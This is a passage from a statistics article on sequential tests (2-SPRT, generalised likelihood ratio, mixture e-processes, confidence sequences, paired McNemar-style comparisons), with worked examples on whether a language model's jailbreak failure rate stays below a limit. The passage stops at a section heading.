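In 1976 Lorden found a simpler test, the 2-SPRT, that comes close to the best one. It adds a third failure rate between the null and the alternative and tracks two log-likelihood ratios. The team passes the model if the ratio for the middle rate against the null reaches ln(1/α) and rejects the model if the ratio for the middle rate against the alternative reaches ln(1/β). The change-of-measure argument applies to each ratio separately, so both error limits hold.

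Stepanov and Novikov choose the middle rate so that the two totals for a model failing at that rate should reach their thresholds at about the same time. For specified failure rates of 5% and 2%, the middle rate is about 3.2%. Each failure then subtracts 0.446 from the total for passing the model and adds 0.470 to the total for rejecting it. Each safe response adds 0.0188 to the total for passing and subtracts 0.0123 from the total for rejecting.

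With these steps, every run of the 2-SPRT ends by about prompt 755. On a graph of failures against prompts, the SPRT's two boundaries are parallel lines that each rise by 3.3 failures per 100 prompts, so the failure count of a model with a 3.3% failure rate can stay between them indefinitely. In the 2-SPRT, the line for passing the model rises by 4.0 failures per 100 prompts and the line for rejecting it rises by 2.6, so the lines meet and the run has to end.

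That limit is more than twice the fixed sample of 311, and a model that never fails now needs 160 responses to pass. Both figures are high because the thresholds are stricter than necessary. Tartakovsky and colleagues show that the real α is at most the nominal α times the probability that a model at the middle rate passes, which is often about a half. In Stepanov and Novikov's simulation, a 2-SPRT with the stricter thresholds averaged 48 observations midway between the hypotheses, compared with 42 for the SPRT. After they lowered the thresholds to match the SPRT's actual error rates, the average fell to 37 and the longest of 20,000 runs fell from 384 observations to 77, but the average increased from about 24 observations to 27 when one of the two hypotheses was exactly true.

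With thresholds adjusted in this way, the 2-SPRT was more than 99% as efficient as the best possible test at the middle value in Lorden's calculations for normal measurements, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky review. The plain SPRT needs fewer observations on average when most candidate models are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but the 2-SPRT is the better choice when many are likely to fall near the limit or when a very long evaluation would delay a release.

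### More than one unknown rate

All of these guarantees require the failure rate to be the only unknown, because with a second unknown, the possible models can no longer be ordered from safer to less safe. In that ordering, the two specified rates mark the hard cases.

Suppose the team wants to know whether candidate A is safer than candidate B. It expects B to fail 5% of the time, so it tests the null "both fail 5% of the time" against the alternative "A fails 2% of the time and B 5%". B's rate is the same under both hypotheses, so B's results cancel out of the likelihood ratio and the test depends only on A's results. If both candidates actually fail 1% of the time, the test will wrongly declare A safer in 99.6% of runs.

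The calculation is correct for the two hypotheses that the team wrote down. But the team meant to refute the claim that A fails at least as often as B. That claim includes every pair of equal rates, and a test with an α of 5% at one pair can have an error rate near 100% at another. Any fixed guess about B's failure rate has this problem, even a corrected one. The team needs either a statistic that does not depend on the rate the two models share, or a test that estimates the unknown rates from the data, as the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test does.

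## Estimating the unknown failure rate with a generalised likelihood ratio

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test uses the failure rate that best fits the results, so the team does not have to guess one. Wald's 1947 book suggested both this method and the alternative of averaging the likelihood ratio over many rates, according to Tartakovsky's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing and Changepoint Detection*. The case of a single model is the easiest to follow and already shows the method's main difficulty.

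### The statistic

After k failures in n prompts, the failure rate that makes the results most probable is the observed rate, p̂ = k/n. The GLR divides the probability of the results at p̂ by their probability at the limit, p₀. Its logarithm is

ln GLR = k ln(p̂/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p₀)) = n × KL(p̂, p₀),

where KL(p̂, p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed rate from the limit. If the observed rate is at or above the limit, the results are no evidence that the model is safe enough, and the logarithm counts as zero.

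Suppose a candidate fails on 2 of its first 155 jailbreak prompts. The observed rate is 1.29%, and its divergence from the 5% limit is 0.0203. Multiplying by 155 gives 3.15, so the GLR is e^3.15, or about 23.4, which is the highest likelihood ratio any fixed alternative could give for these results. Fixed alternatives of 0.5%, 1% and 2% give 11.9, 22.0 and 18.6.

*Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2021) explains the gain with a graph of evidence per prompt against the observed rate. A fixed alternative gives a straight line that touches the divergence curve where the observed rate equals the alternative and lies below it everywhere else. The GLR follows the curve, so it loses no evidence when the true rate differs from the one the team expected. Updating it also takes little computation, because it depends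 only on the numbers of prompts and failures.

### A rule for passing or turning away

The team still wants an indifference zone from 2% to 5%. It can run two one-sided GLR tests at once, one in each direction, as Shin and colleagues suggest for tests that must limit both errors:

1. Grade a response and compute the observed rate.
2. Compute the evidence for passing, which is the largest log-likelihood ratio against 5% that any rate of 2% or less can give. If the observed rate is 2% or less, this is n × KL(p̂, 5%). Otherwise, it is the SPRT's running total with an alternative of 2%.
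3. Compute the evidence for turning the model away, which is the largest log-likelihood ratio against 2% that any rate of 5% or more can give.
4. Pass the model if the evidence for passing reaches its threshold, and turn it away if the evidence against it reaches its own. Otherwise, send another prompt.

The candidate with 2 failures in 155 has a log-likelihood ratio of 3.15 in favour of passing. A candidate with 6 failures in 60 would have a log-likelihood ratio of 5.06 in favour of rejection, because its results are 157 times as probable at a 10% failure rate as at 2%.

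The rule is complete except for the two thresholds. An obvious choice for passing is ln(1/α), the strict SPRT threshold. At α = 5% this is 3.00, which the candidate's statistic has exceeded.

### Why ln(1/α) is too low

The SPRT's change-of-measure argument uses one fixed alternative, a failure rate of 2%. Every passing sequence is at least 20 times as probable under that alternative as under a failure rate of 5%, and the probabilities of these sequences under the alternative add up to at most 1.

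This argument fails for the GLR because the GLR uses the data twice, first to choose the alternative and then to measure the evidence for it. Each passing sequence is still 20 times as probable under some safer rate, but that rate differs between sequences. The probabilities under the safer rates therefore come from different models, and their sum can exceed 1.

We can calculate the effect on the error rate exactly for the jailbreak example. The table shows when a GLR test with a threshold of ln 20 would pass a model, and how often it would wrongly pass one that fails 5% of the time.

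| Failures when the model passes | Prompt at which it passes | Rate chosen as the alternative | Share of 5% models passed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 4.85% |
| 1 | 113 | 0.9% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 151 | 1.3% | 0.59% |
| 3 | 186 | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| 4 or more | 218 or later | 1.8–2% | 1.97% |

The total error is about 8.8%, above the allowed 5%. Failure-free runs alone account for almost all of the allowed 5% by prompt 59. The error reaches 6.4% by prompt 155, so a GLR of 23.4 doesn't justify stopping at α = 5%.

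The same results would have been enough in a fixed-size test. If the team had decided beforehand to send exactly 155 prompts and check the results once, a model with a 5% failure rate would have had only a 1.5% chance of failing at most twice. The sequential test requires stronger evidence because it lets the team stop at any prompt.

The indifference zone also lets the test use a constant threshold. If the team drops the zone and lets the alternative be any rate below 5%, the likelihood ratio for a model at exactly 5% will eventually cross any constant threshold. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, as it did for the repeated 5% test. The threshold then has to rise as the sample grows, unless the team caps the number of prompts.

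Small samples cause a different problem at the rejection boundary. After one failure in one response, the best-fitting failure rate is 100%, and the likelihood ratio against 2% is 50. With a threshold of ln(1/β) = 2.30 on the log of this ratio, the rule would reject a model for a single failure in its first two prompts. This would happen in 4% of runs for a model with a 2% failure rate, using up two-fifths of the 10% allowed for β. The SPRT never rejects a model before its third failure.

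### Schwarz and the cost of testing

Much of the early theory of GLR tests aimed to minimise total loss. In 1962, Gideon Schwarz assigned a loss of 1 to each wrong decision and c to each observation, and looked for the test with the lowest average loss when c is very small. In the present example, his test tracks n × KL(p̂, 5%) and n × KL(p̂, 2%), and stops when the larger one reaches ln(1/c). The model passes if the observed rate is below 3.3%, where the two divergences are equal, and is rejected if the rate is above that.

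Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, points out that Schwarz's test is Lorden's 2-SPRT with the fixed middle rate replaced by the current estimate. Like the 2-SPRT, it always ends, because it uses the observed rate even inside the indifference zone, and no observed rate can be close to both 2% and 5%. With a threshold of 3.00, every run ends by about prompt 850. The rule with two one-sided tests has no such limit because it behaves like the SPRT inside the zone.

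Schwarz derives his threshold from costs rather than from α and β. As c shrinks, the ratio of his test's average cost to the lowest possible cost tends to 1, which statisticians call first-order optimality. We can infer little from this about a particular evaluation with a particular α.

### Lorden's corrections

Gary Lorden refined the rule in an unpublished 1977 manuscript. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, he lowered the threshold by ½ ln ln(1/c), where c is the cost of a single observation, and added weights that depend on the estimated rate and correct for overshoot. With both changes, the amount by which the rule's average cost exceeds the lowest possible becomes negligible compared with c.

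The overshoot correction can be large. For failure rates of 40% and 60%, it is a factor of about 15, equivalent to lowering the log threshold by 2.7. But the correction is hard to compute for most models, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky say that only part of Lorden's optimisation is usually feasible.

For a team that has to respect α, Lorden's approximation to the error rate is more useful. When the threshold a is large, the probability of wrongly rejecting the null is close to

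C × √a × e^(−a),

where C depends on the hypotheses and the weights. The naive threshold assumes that the error is at most e^(−a). The extra factor √a grows with the threshold, so as α gets stricter, ln(1/α) misses its target by a larger multiple.

The formula gives a C of about 1 for Schwarz's rule for 5% against 2% with its constant threshold. It predicts an error of about 9% at a threshold of ln 20. Reducing the predicted error to 5% requires a threshold of about 3.7.

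This is an approximation, not an upper bound. Bartroff and Tartakovsky state that no strict bounds on the errors of Lorden's test are available. In *Nearly optimal sequential tests of composite hypotheses revisited*, Tartakovsky calls it "practically impossible" to design thresholds that guarantee given error limits for tests of this kind. That statement concerns a very general setting, with many hypotheses and dependent data, and a single failure rate is much easier to handle.

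### Lai's boundary

The theory of Schwarz and Lorden keeps the indifference zone fixed as the cost of each observation shrinks. Herman Chernoff had studied the problem without an indifference zone and found a much more complicated solution, which Schwarz's test does not reproduce when its two hypotheses are set equal. Lai (1988), in *Nearly Optimal Sequential Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, resolved the discrepancy with one class of tests that covers both cases.

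Lai kept Schwarz's two quantities but replaced the constant threshold with a boundary, g(cn), that changes with the number of observations. For small values of cn, it is close to ln(1/(cn)). (The review by Tartakovsky and colleagues prints the boundary as |log g(cn)|, but the conditions it places on g fit only g(cn), which is also the form Lai gives in 2001.) If a wrong decision is as bad as having to run 100,000 prompts, the leading term, ln(1/(cn)), is 9.2 at prompt 10, 6.9 at prompt 100 and 4.6 at prompt 1,000. The test therefore requires much stronger evidence early on, when the estimated failure rate is still unreliable. This also prevents it from rejecting a model because of one unlucky first response.

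With an indifference zone, Lai proved that the test is first-order optimal at every failure rate, provided that both error probabilities shrink at comparable rates. As they tend to zero, the average number of prompts approaches

ln(1/c) / J(p),

where J(p) is the larger of the true rate's divergences from 5% and from 2%. No test with the same error probabilities can do better to first order. The SPRT has an exact optimality property, but only at the two specified rates. Lai's result is approximate, but it also covers a model that never fails, one at 1% and one in the middle of the zone. Simulations in the 1988 paper showed the test performing almost as well as a 2-SPRT that knows the true rate.

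The relative gap shrinks slowly as the error probability α falls. For Lorden's version of the GLR test, Bartroff and Tartakovsky give the gap as of the order of ln ln(1/α) / ln(1/α), which is 0.37 at α = 5% and still 0.19 at α = one in a million. The true gap also depends on an unknown constant, but the optimality result clearly doesn't guarantee a saving of a few per cent in an ordinary evaluation.

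Without an indifference zone, the test needs only the 5% limit. It continues until n × KL(p̂, 5%) reaches the boundary, then passes the model if the observed failure rate is below 5% and fails it if the rate is above. This is a reasonable way to minimise average loss when both errors are equally bad, but it is a poor fit for a safety limit. Because the test always ends in a decision, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% will pass in roughly half of runs, and no choice of c reduces that pass rate to 5%. A team that wants α to hold right up to the limit needs either an indifference zone or a test that may continue indefinitely without passing the model.

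### Thresholds with a proven error limit

Several authors have derived thresholds that keep the error below α at any sample size. Lorden gave one in 1973 for the one-sided GLR test with an indifference zone. If D is the divergence between the two edges of the zone, a constant threshold g that is larger than D limits the error to

(1 + g/D) × e^(−g).

For 5% against 2%, D is 0.0121, and an error limit of 5% requires a threshold of 9.7.

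Shin and colleagues obtain a lower threshold by dividing the run into stretches, each a fixed multiple as long as the one before. Within a stretch, one fixed alternative replaces all the rates that the GLR might use, so the ordinary change-of-measure bound applies. Adding up these bounds gives a bound for the whole run. Shorter stretches make each bound tighter but add more bounds to the sum, so Shin and colleagues choose the length that gives the best total. In the jailbreak example, the threshold is 7.9.

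Their method also works without a zone, but the number of stretches is then infinite and the threshold must rise with n. One version is

c × [ln(1/α) + 2 ln(ln(cn)/ln c)],

where c is now any constant above 1. At prompt 155, the best choice of c gives about 11.6. Such a test can in principle pass any model whose rate is below 5%, however close to the limit, but it may take a very long time. A 4% model would typically need about 11,700 prompts. Shin and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because a theorem by Roger Farrell sets a lower bound on the average sample size that rises in the same way near the limit.

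Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, give a threshold designed for a harder problem, in which the evaluator samples several unknown distributions and chooses at each step which to sample next. For one model it is

3 ln(1 + ln n) + T(ln(1/α)),

where T is a function that they define numerically. T(x) grows like x when x is large but is much bigger than x at ordinary error levels. At prompt 155 and α = 5%, the first term is 5.4 and the whole threshold is about 18. The authors note that T seems to be too large by roughly 10. They accept this because the result covers failure counts and many other kinds of data, and because it lets evaluators add up evidence from several candidates.

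A team with a fixed budget can use a bound by Aurélien Garivier and Olivier Cappé, which Kaufmann and Koolen restate. The bound needs no indifference zone, but it holds only up to a chosen maximum number of observations. With a maximum of 1,000 prompts, the threshold is 8.0.

The candidate's 3.15 is far below all these figures. To reach the threshold of 7.9, a model with two failures would have to get to prompt 269 without a third.

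### Calculating the error directly

The proven thresholds are so high because each uses one formula to cover a wide class of problems. When a single failure rate is unknown and the team has set an indifference zone, the team can calculate the error instead of relying on these thresholds.

As with the SPRT, and for the same reason, a model with a failure rate above 5% passes no more often than one at exactly 5%. A short program can therefore assume a rate of 5%, track the probability of each failure count among the runs that have not yet passed, and add up the probability of passing. A run has no fixed end, but the program can stop once there are enough failures that any later pass would occur at an observed rate above 2%. The statistic is then the same as the SPRT's, so the change-of-measure argument bounds the remaining error.

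When testing a failure rate of 5% against 2%, a log-GLR threshold of 3.65, equivalent to a GLR of 38 instead of 20, keeps the error to about 4.9%. This limit holds at every sample size without a large-sample approximation. It still holds if the team adds a boundary for rejecting models, because that boundary can only remove runs that might have passed. The team can set the rejection boundary with the same calculation at a failure rate of 2%.

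| Threshold for passing | Requires | Log threshold at prompt 155 | Safe responses in a row needed to pass | Is the 5% error limit guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1/α) | – | 3.0 | 59 | No: the error is 8.8% even with a zone |
| Direct calculation | Zone | 3.65 | 72 | Yes |
| Lorden's 1977 approximation | Zone | 3.7 | 72 | Only approximately, for small α |
| Shin and colleagues, constant | Zone | 7.9 | 154 | Yes |
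| Garivier and Cappé | Cap of 1,000 prompts | 8.0 | 157 | Yes |
| Lorden's 1973 bound | Zone | 9.7 | 189 | Yes |
| Shin and colleagues, rising | – | 11.6 | 231 | Yes |
| Kaufmann and Koolen | – | About 18 | Over 350 | Yes |

The table omits Lai's boundary because it is derived from the cost of an observation. A team could use its shape and calculate the resulting error rates in the same way, but the optimality theorem alone doesn't give the limit for α = 5%.

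With the calculated threshold, the candidate with 2 failures in 155 would pass at prompt 168 if its next 13 responses were safe. The next table compares this GLR test with an SPRT that uses the strict threshold of 1/α.

| Failures so far | SPRT with a 2% alternative passes at prompt | GLR test passes at prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 72 |
| 1 | 127 | 128 |
| 2 | 158 | 168 |
| 3 | 188 | 204 |
| 4 | 219 | 238 |

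The GLR test needs 25 fewer prompts than the SPRT on a model that never fails, and 10 to 19 more on one that fails two to four times. It suits a team that expects some candidates to fail far less than 2% of the time but can't say how much less. If most good candidates are likely to fail about 2% of the time, the SPRT is better.

The direct calculation is harder to extend to two unknown rates because the hardest case is no longer a single known rate. It also requires each result to be either a failure or a non-failure. For severity scores between 0 and 1, the team would need a general bound such as Shin and colleagues' bound, which covers both these scores and counts.

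Changing the statistic can also make the threshold ln(1/α) valid again. Tartakovsky studies a test that estimates the failure rate from earlier responses only and uses that estimate as the alternative for the next response. Because no response influences the alternative it is tested against, the change-of-measure argument holds. The test loses some information, since each estimate leaves out the newest result. If the estimate is the number of failures plus one half, divided by the number of prompts plus one, a model that never fails needs 116 responses to pass. Averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of failure rates also makes the threshold valid. With equal weight on every rate below 5%, the 2 failures in 155 responses give a ratio of about 11, well short of the required 20.

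## Averaging over failure rates to keep the guarantee at every sample size

The GLR test needs a raised threshold because it picks the best-fitting failure rate after seeing the results. A mixture test commits to its alternative beforehand, but the alternative is an average over many rates. The team chooses a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible failure rates that add up to 1. After k failures in n prompts, it averages the likelihood ratio with those weights:

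M = ∫ w(p) × (p/0.05)^k × ((1 − p)/0.95)^(n − k) dp.

The model passes when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%.

With equal weight on every failure rate from 0 to 5%, the candidate with 2 failures in 155 jailbreak prompts has an M of 10.8, so sampling continues. The SPRT's ratio for the same results is 18.6 and the GLR is 23.4. All three come from one curve, which gives the likelihood ratio of each alternative rate to 5%. The curve rises from 0.9 at a rate of 0.1% to a peak near 1.3%, then falls to 8.7 at 3% and 3.2 at 4%. The GLR is the curve's highest point, the SPRT uses its height at 2%, and M is its average height. Rates near 0 and near 5% fit these results poorly and pull the average down. The candidate would pass at prompt 174 if its next 19 responses were safe.

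### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 1/α is valid at every sample size because of an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, which can be proved in a few lines.

After any set of results, the mixture implies a probability m that the next response will be a failure. This is the average of the possible rates, weighted by the prior and by how well each rate has fitted the results so far. A failure multiplies M by m/0.05, and a safe response multiplies it by (1 − m)/0.95. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

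0.05 × m/0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − m)/0.95 = m + (1 − m) = 1.

M starts at 1 and therefore has an expected value of 1 after every prompt. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. Suppose the team stops when M reaches 20, or at prompt n if M has not reached 20 by then. The expected value of M when the team stops is still 1. Runs that reached 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to this expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20 × P(M reaches 20 by prompt n) ≤ 1, and the probability is at most 5%. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of prompts.

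The bound is nearly tight here. A safe response multiplies M by at most 1/0.95, so M is at most 21.1 when the model passes. With unlimited sampling, a model that fails exactly 5% of the time therefore passes in 4.75% to 5% of runs.

### Why the prior must stay below the limit

The null covers every failure rate of 5% or more, but the proof so far covers only a rate of exactly 5%. It extends to higher rates if the prior puts weight only on rates below 5%. Then m is always below 5%, so each failure lowers M and each safe response raises it. A model with a failure rate above 5% fails more often than one at 5%, so its average multiplier is below 1.

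A prior that extends above the limit breaks this argument. If the prior gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 100%, a model that fails on its first two prompts has an M of 133 and would pass at once. These results do refute a rate of exactly 5%, but because the model is far worse.

Averaging over the null as well causes a different problem. Wald's original proposal put a prior on each side and divided one average by the other. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, points out that this limits only the average error over the null, and that a bound on the largest error is generally unknown. For example, if the team spreads weight evenly over failure rates from 0 to 5% for the alternative and from 5% to 100% for the null, the ratio reaches 20 after only 14 safe responses. A model with a 5% failure rate gives 14 safe responses in a row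 49% of the time. The average error still stays below 5% because most of the null prior's weight is on failure rates so high that a model would almost never pass.

### Adapting the alternative as results arrive

In the early 1970s, Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund developed the test that takes its alternative from only earlier responses. Its average multiplier is still 1 when the true failure rate is 5%, so Ville's inequality applies to it too.

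The estimates also have to stay below the limit, but the earlier formula, (failures + ½) / (prompts + 1), starts at 50%. If the team caps the estimate at 2%, a model that never fails passes after 80 prompts instead of 116.

The order of the results now matters. If the candidate's two failures come on its first two prompts, its ratio after 155 prompts is 19.9. If they come on prompts 75 and 110, the ratio is 8.0. At the start, the cap holds the estimate at 2%, and a failure divides the ratio by only 2.5. By prompt 75, the estimate has fallen to 0.67%, so a failure is less probable under the alternative and divides the ratio by 7.5. The mixture ratio for 2 failures in 155 prompts is the same whatever their order.

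This kind of test can be read as a bet against the null, an interpretation that *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) sets out in detail. A bettor starts with one unit of money and can buy tickets on the next response. If the odds are fair for a 5% failure rate, a ticket that pays 1 on a failure costs 0.05, and a ticket that pays 1 on a safe response costs 0.95. A bettor who expects a 2% failure rate spends 2% of the money on failure and 98% on safety. A safe response then increases the money by 3.2%, and a failure leaves 40% of it. If the true rate is 5% or more, no strategy that bets on safety in this way makes money on average, so turning one unit into 20 is strong evidence against the null. The money grows fastest in the long run when the bettor uses the true failure rate, and its growth rate is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the null.

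The mixture test is also a betting strategy that uses m as the expected failure rate. For yes-or-no results, it is therefore an adaptive test whose estimate is the average rate under the updated prior.

### E-processes

Both statistics are e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that are never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution in the null. The stopping rule can depend on the results and need not be planned. Ville's inequality holds for every e-process. Ramdas and Wang show that any sequential test that keeps the false-positive rate at or below α amounts to comparing some e-process with 1/α, so considering only e-processes excludes no valid test.

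The definition also lets one team continue another's work. If the first team runs out of money with an M of 10.8, a second team can start a new e-process on fresh prompts and multiply the two values. The second team needs a value of about 1.85 to bring the product to 20. It can design its test after seeing the first team's results, as long as the model, the null and the prompt population stay the same. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because their validity depends on what the first team would have done if its results had been different.

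### Nulls with more than one unknown

No single failure rate can represent a null hypothesis with two unknown rates, such as "A fails at least as often as B". Ramdas and Wang describe two general remedies.

Universal inference divides by the highest likelihood that any distribution in the null gives to the results. The numerator is a mixture or an adaptive product, as before. Because the denominator is at least as large as the likelihood under the true null distribution, the ratio never exceeds the one from a valid test of that distribution. The method fits the null to all the data, but the alternative's prediction for each response uses only earlier responses, whereas the GLR fits both to all the data. For one model, this makes no practical difference, since M can exceed 1 only if the observed failure rate is below 5%, and the best-fitting null rate is then 5% anyway.

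Reverse information projection instead uses the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the alternative, chosen from among the null's members, mixtures and limits. The likelihood ratio of the alternative to this distribution is the e-value with the largest expected logarithm when the alternative is true, and it is never smaller than the universal-inference ratio for the same alternative. Li proved much of the mathematics in 1999, and Ramdas and Wang credit Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen with first describing how the projection yields optimal e-values.

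The earlier comparison of A at 2% with B at 5% went wrong because it fixed both null rates at 5%. If each model gets its own random prompts, the projection sets both null rates at 3.5%, halfway between the two guesses. For one response from each model, with a shared true rate r, the average multiplier is then

1 − (0.444 × (r − 0.035))²,

which is never above 1. It is lower still if A fails more often than B. The threshold of 20 is therefore valid over the whole null, whatever the two rates are. The cost is slower progress. When the guesses of 2% and 5% are right, evidence grows by 0.0069 per pair of responses, and reaching 20 takes about 440 pairs on average.

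Projection has two drawbacks in harder problems. The ratios at successive sample sizes don't always form an e-process, though Ramdas and Wang fix this by dividing the initial stake among the sample sizes. Enlarging the null can also increase the evidence against it, which is hard to interpret. Universal inference avoids this second problem but has somewhat less power.

Grünwald and his colleagues also proposed choosing the e-value whose worst-case growth over the alternative is highest. For the claims "5% or more" and "2% or less", this e-value is the SPRT's likelihood ratio with the alternative set at 2%. Ramdas and Wang consider this criterion pessimistic because the resulting test does not adapt to a model whose failure rate is far below 2%.

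### Confidence sequences

The team can also find which failure rates are still plausible. It runs a separate e-process against each possible limit and rules out a limit when its e-process reaches 20. The remaining rates form a 95% confidence sequence, a range that is updated after every prompt. The probability that this range contains the true rate at all sample sizes simultaneously is at least 95%.

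For the candidate with 2 failures in 155 responses, putting equal weight on all failure rates below each limit gives an upper bound of 5.6%. An ordinary one-sided bound would be 4.0%, but it is valid only if the team fixed the number of prompts at 155 in advance. The first bound is higher because it remains valid when the team checks the results after every response. If the next 19 responses are safe, this bound drops below 5% at prompt 174, which is also when the mixture test passes the model.

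A confidence sequence remains valid after the decision, so the team can keep testing a deployed model and report a tighter bound. Shin and colleagues construct sequences that stay close to a standard fixed-sample bound over a range of sample sizes that the user chooses. A team that expects to stop somewhere between 100 and 500 prompts could tune its sequence to that range.

### Comparing the statistics

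The next table shows each test applied to the jailbreak example at α = 5%. The GLR test uses the calculated threshold and an alternative hypothesis of 2% or less.

| Test | Ratio after 2 failures in 155 | Threshold | Passes with no failures at prompt | Passes with 2 failures at prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT, alternative of 2% | 18.6 | 20 | 97 | 158 |
| GLR | 23.4 | 38 | 72 | 168 |
| Mixture, equal weight on 0–5% | 10.8 | 20 | 88 | 174 |
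| Mixture, equal weight on 0–2% | 16.7 | 20 | 71 | 160 |
| Mixture, equal weight on 0–0.5% | 4.9 | 20 | 62 | 185 |
| Adaptive, failures on prompts 1 and 2 | 19.9 | 20 | 80 | 156 |
| Adaptive, failures on prompts 75 and 110 | 8.0 | 20 | 80 | 181 |

The mixture over 0–2% passes a model sooner than the GLR test if the model has failed at most four times, and later if it has failed five or more times. The mixture's threshold needs no special calculation. The prior affects how long the test takes but not its α. Compared with the 0–2% prior, a prior with all its weight on rates below 0.5% needs 9 fewer prompts for a model that never fails and 25 more for a model that fails twice.

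*Almost Optimal Sequential Tests of Discrete Composite Hypotheses* (Fellouris and Tartakovsky, 2012) compares mixture and GLR tests when the alternative is a finite list of distributions. As the error limits shrink, the average sample size of both tests stays within a constant of the smallest possible under each alternative, whatever fixed weights are used. The paper's GLR test multiplies each likelihood ratio by its weight before taking the largest. If the weights add up to 1, the largest weighted ratio cannot exceed the weighted sum, so 1/α is a valid threshold for both tests.

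Fellouris and Tartakovsky simulated a signal that may appear in one of three channels of different strengths. At an α of 1%, the mixture test took an average of 59.9 observations for the weak signal, 17.8 for the medium and 6.2 for the strong, while the weighted GLR test took 59.4, 19.4 and 7.3. At an α of 0.001%, the gap for the strong signal was smaller, with averages of 14.3 and 15.0. They conclude that the two tests perform essentially alike.

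That conclusion may not carry over to neighbouring failure rates at an α of 5%. In the simulations, one alternative usually fits the data much better than the others, so the sum is close to its largest term. But failure rates of 1%, 1.5% and 2% fit 2 failures in 155 about equally well. If the team gives equal weights of one fifth to 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the mixture ratio is 15.2 and the largest weighted ratio is 4.6. With the threshold at 20 for both, the mixture test would finish much sooner. The GLR test needs a threshold calculated for the particular problem to finish about as soon.

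The same work gives a rough estimate of how much more evidence a test needs when the true alternative is unknown. A mixture is never smaller than any one of its likelihood ratios times that ratio's weight. With K equally weighted alternatives, the test therefore needs at most ln K more log-evidence than an SPRT designed for the true alternative. For five rates this is 1.61, which is 54% of the log threshold at an α of 5% but only 12% at one in a million. The choice of weights therefore matters most when the error limit is lenient. Fellouris and Tartakovsky found that equal or nearly equal weights in the statistic lost little efficiency under any alternative, whereas weights that favoured the weakest or the strongest signals could perform badly on the others.

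They also note that adaptive tests are generally less efficient than GLR tests but easier to compute. An adaptive test needs only one multiplication per response, while a mixture or GLR test may need a new calculation over all the data, sometimes on a grid of possible rates. The difference can matter for complicated models of the data, but with failure counts a computer can update any of the three almost instantly. The mixture is the better default for testing one model against a limit, with a prior over the failure rates at which the team would like a model to pass.

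### What limits β

An e-process against "5% or more" limits only α. A model with a 10% failure rate will probably never pass, but the test has no rule for stopping and rejecting it. Under the prior on 0–5%, every model with a rate below 5% eventually passes if sampling never ends, so β is zero until the team sets a sampling budget.

A cap on the number of prompts can make β very large. With the prior on 0–2% and a cap of 100 prompts, a model can pass only if it has no failures in the first 71. A model with a 2% failure rate has a 24% chance of doing this, so β is 76%. To keep β at 10%, the team has to calculate the cap that gives that model a 90% chance of passing.

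The team can instead run a second e-process with the hypotheses swapped, so that the null is a failure rate of 2% or less and the prior covers rates of 5% or more. The team rejects the model if this process reaches 1/β, which is 10, before the first reaches 20. Ville's inequality then limits both error rates, and every run ends eventually, but as with the SPRT, runs can be long for a model inside the indifference zone.

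## Comparing two models on the same prompts

The projection test compares candidates A and B on separate prompts, and the team has to guess both failure rates to set it up. If both candidates answer the same prompts, the team needs only one guess. Each prompt then has four possible results: neither candidate fails, both fail, only A fails, or only B fails. A prompt is discordant if exactly one candidate fails on it.

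A's failure rate is the probability that both fail plus the probability that only A fails. B's is the probability that both fail plus the probability that only B fails. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part:

p_A − p_B = P(only A fails) − P(only B fails).

A is safer than B exactly when A is less likely to be the model that fails on a discordant prompt, where only one of them fails. Let θ be the probability that A is the model that fails on such a prompt. The null hypothesis "A fails at least as often as B" becomes θ ≥ ½, a claim about a single proportion. The probability that the models agree on a prompt does not depend on θ, so the prompts on which they agree cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

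The fixed-sample version is McNemar's test, which researchers often use to compare language models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, drops the items that two models both get right or both get wrong and tests whether the rest split like tosses of a fair coin. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a large-sample approximation to the same test.

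### A sequential test on discordant prompts

An SPRT needs an alternative value of θ. If the team expects A to fail on 2% of prompts and B on 5%, independently, then only A fails on 1.9% and only B on 4.9%, so θ is about 0.28. Starting from 1, the likelihood ratio changes as follows:

- if only B fails, multiply by 0.72/0.5 = 1.44;
- if only A fails, multiply by 0.28/0.5 = 0.56;
- if the candidates agree, leave it unchanged.

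The team declares A safer when the ratio reaches 20. The average multiplier on a discordant prompt is 1 if θ is ½ and below 1 if θ is higher. By Ville's inequality, if A is no safer than B, the team will declare it safer at most 5% of the time, whatever the two models' failure rates are. The earlier test that fixed B's failure rate at 5% did not guarantee this limit.

A team with no guess for θ can use a mixture with equal weight on all values from 0 to ½. It costs little here:

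| Prompts on which only A fails | "Only B" prompts needed, θ = 0.28 | "Only B" prompts needed, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 17 | 18 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a mixture e-process to pairs of models ranked next to each other on leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the e-process leaves five of the nine pairs unresolved, one more than McNemar's test does at a fixed sample size, because the e-process has a stricter threshold.

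### How much pairing saves

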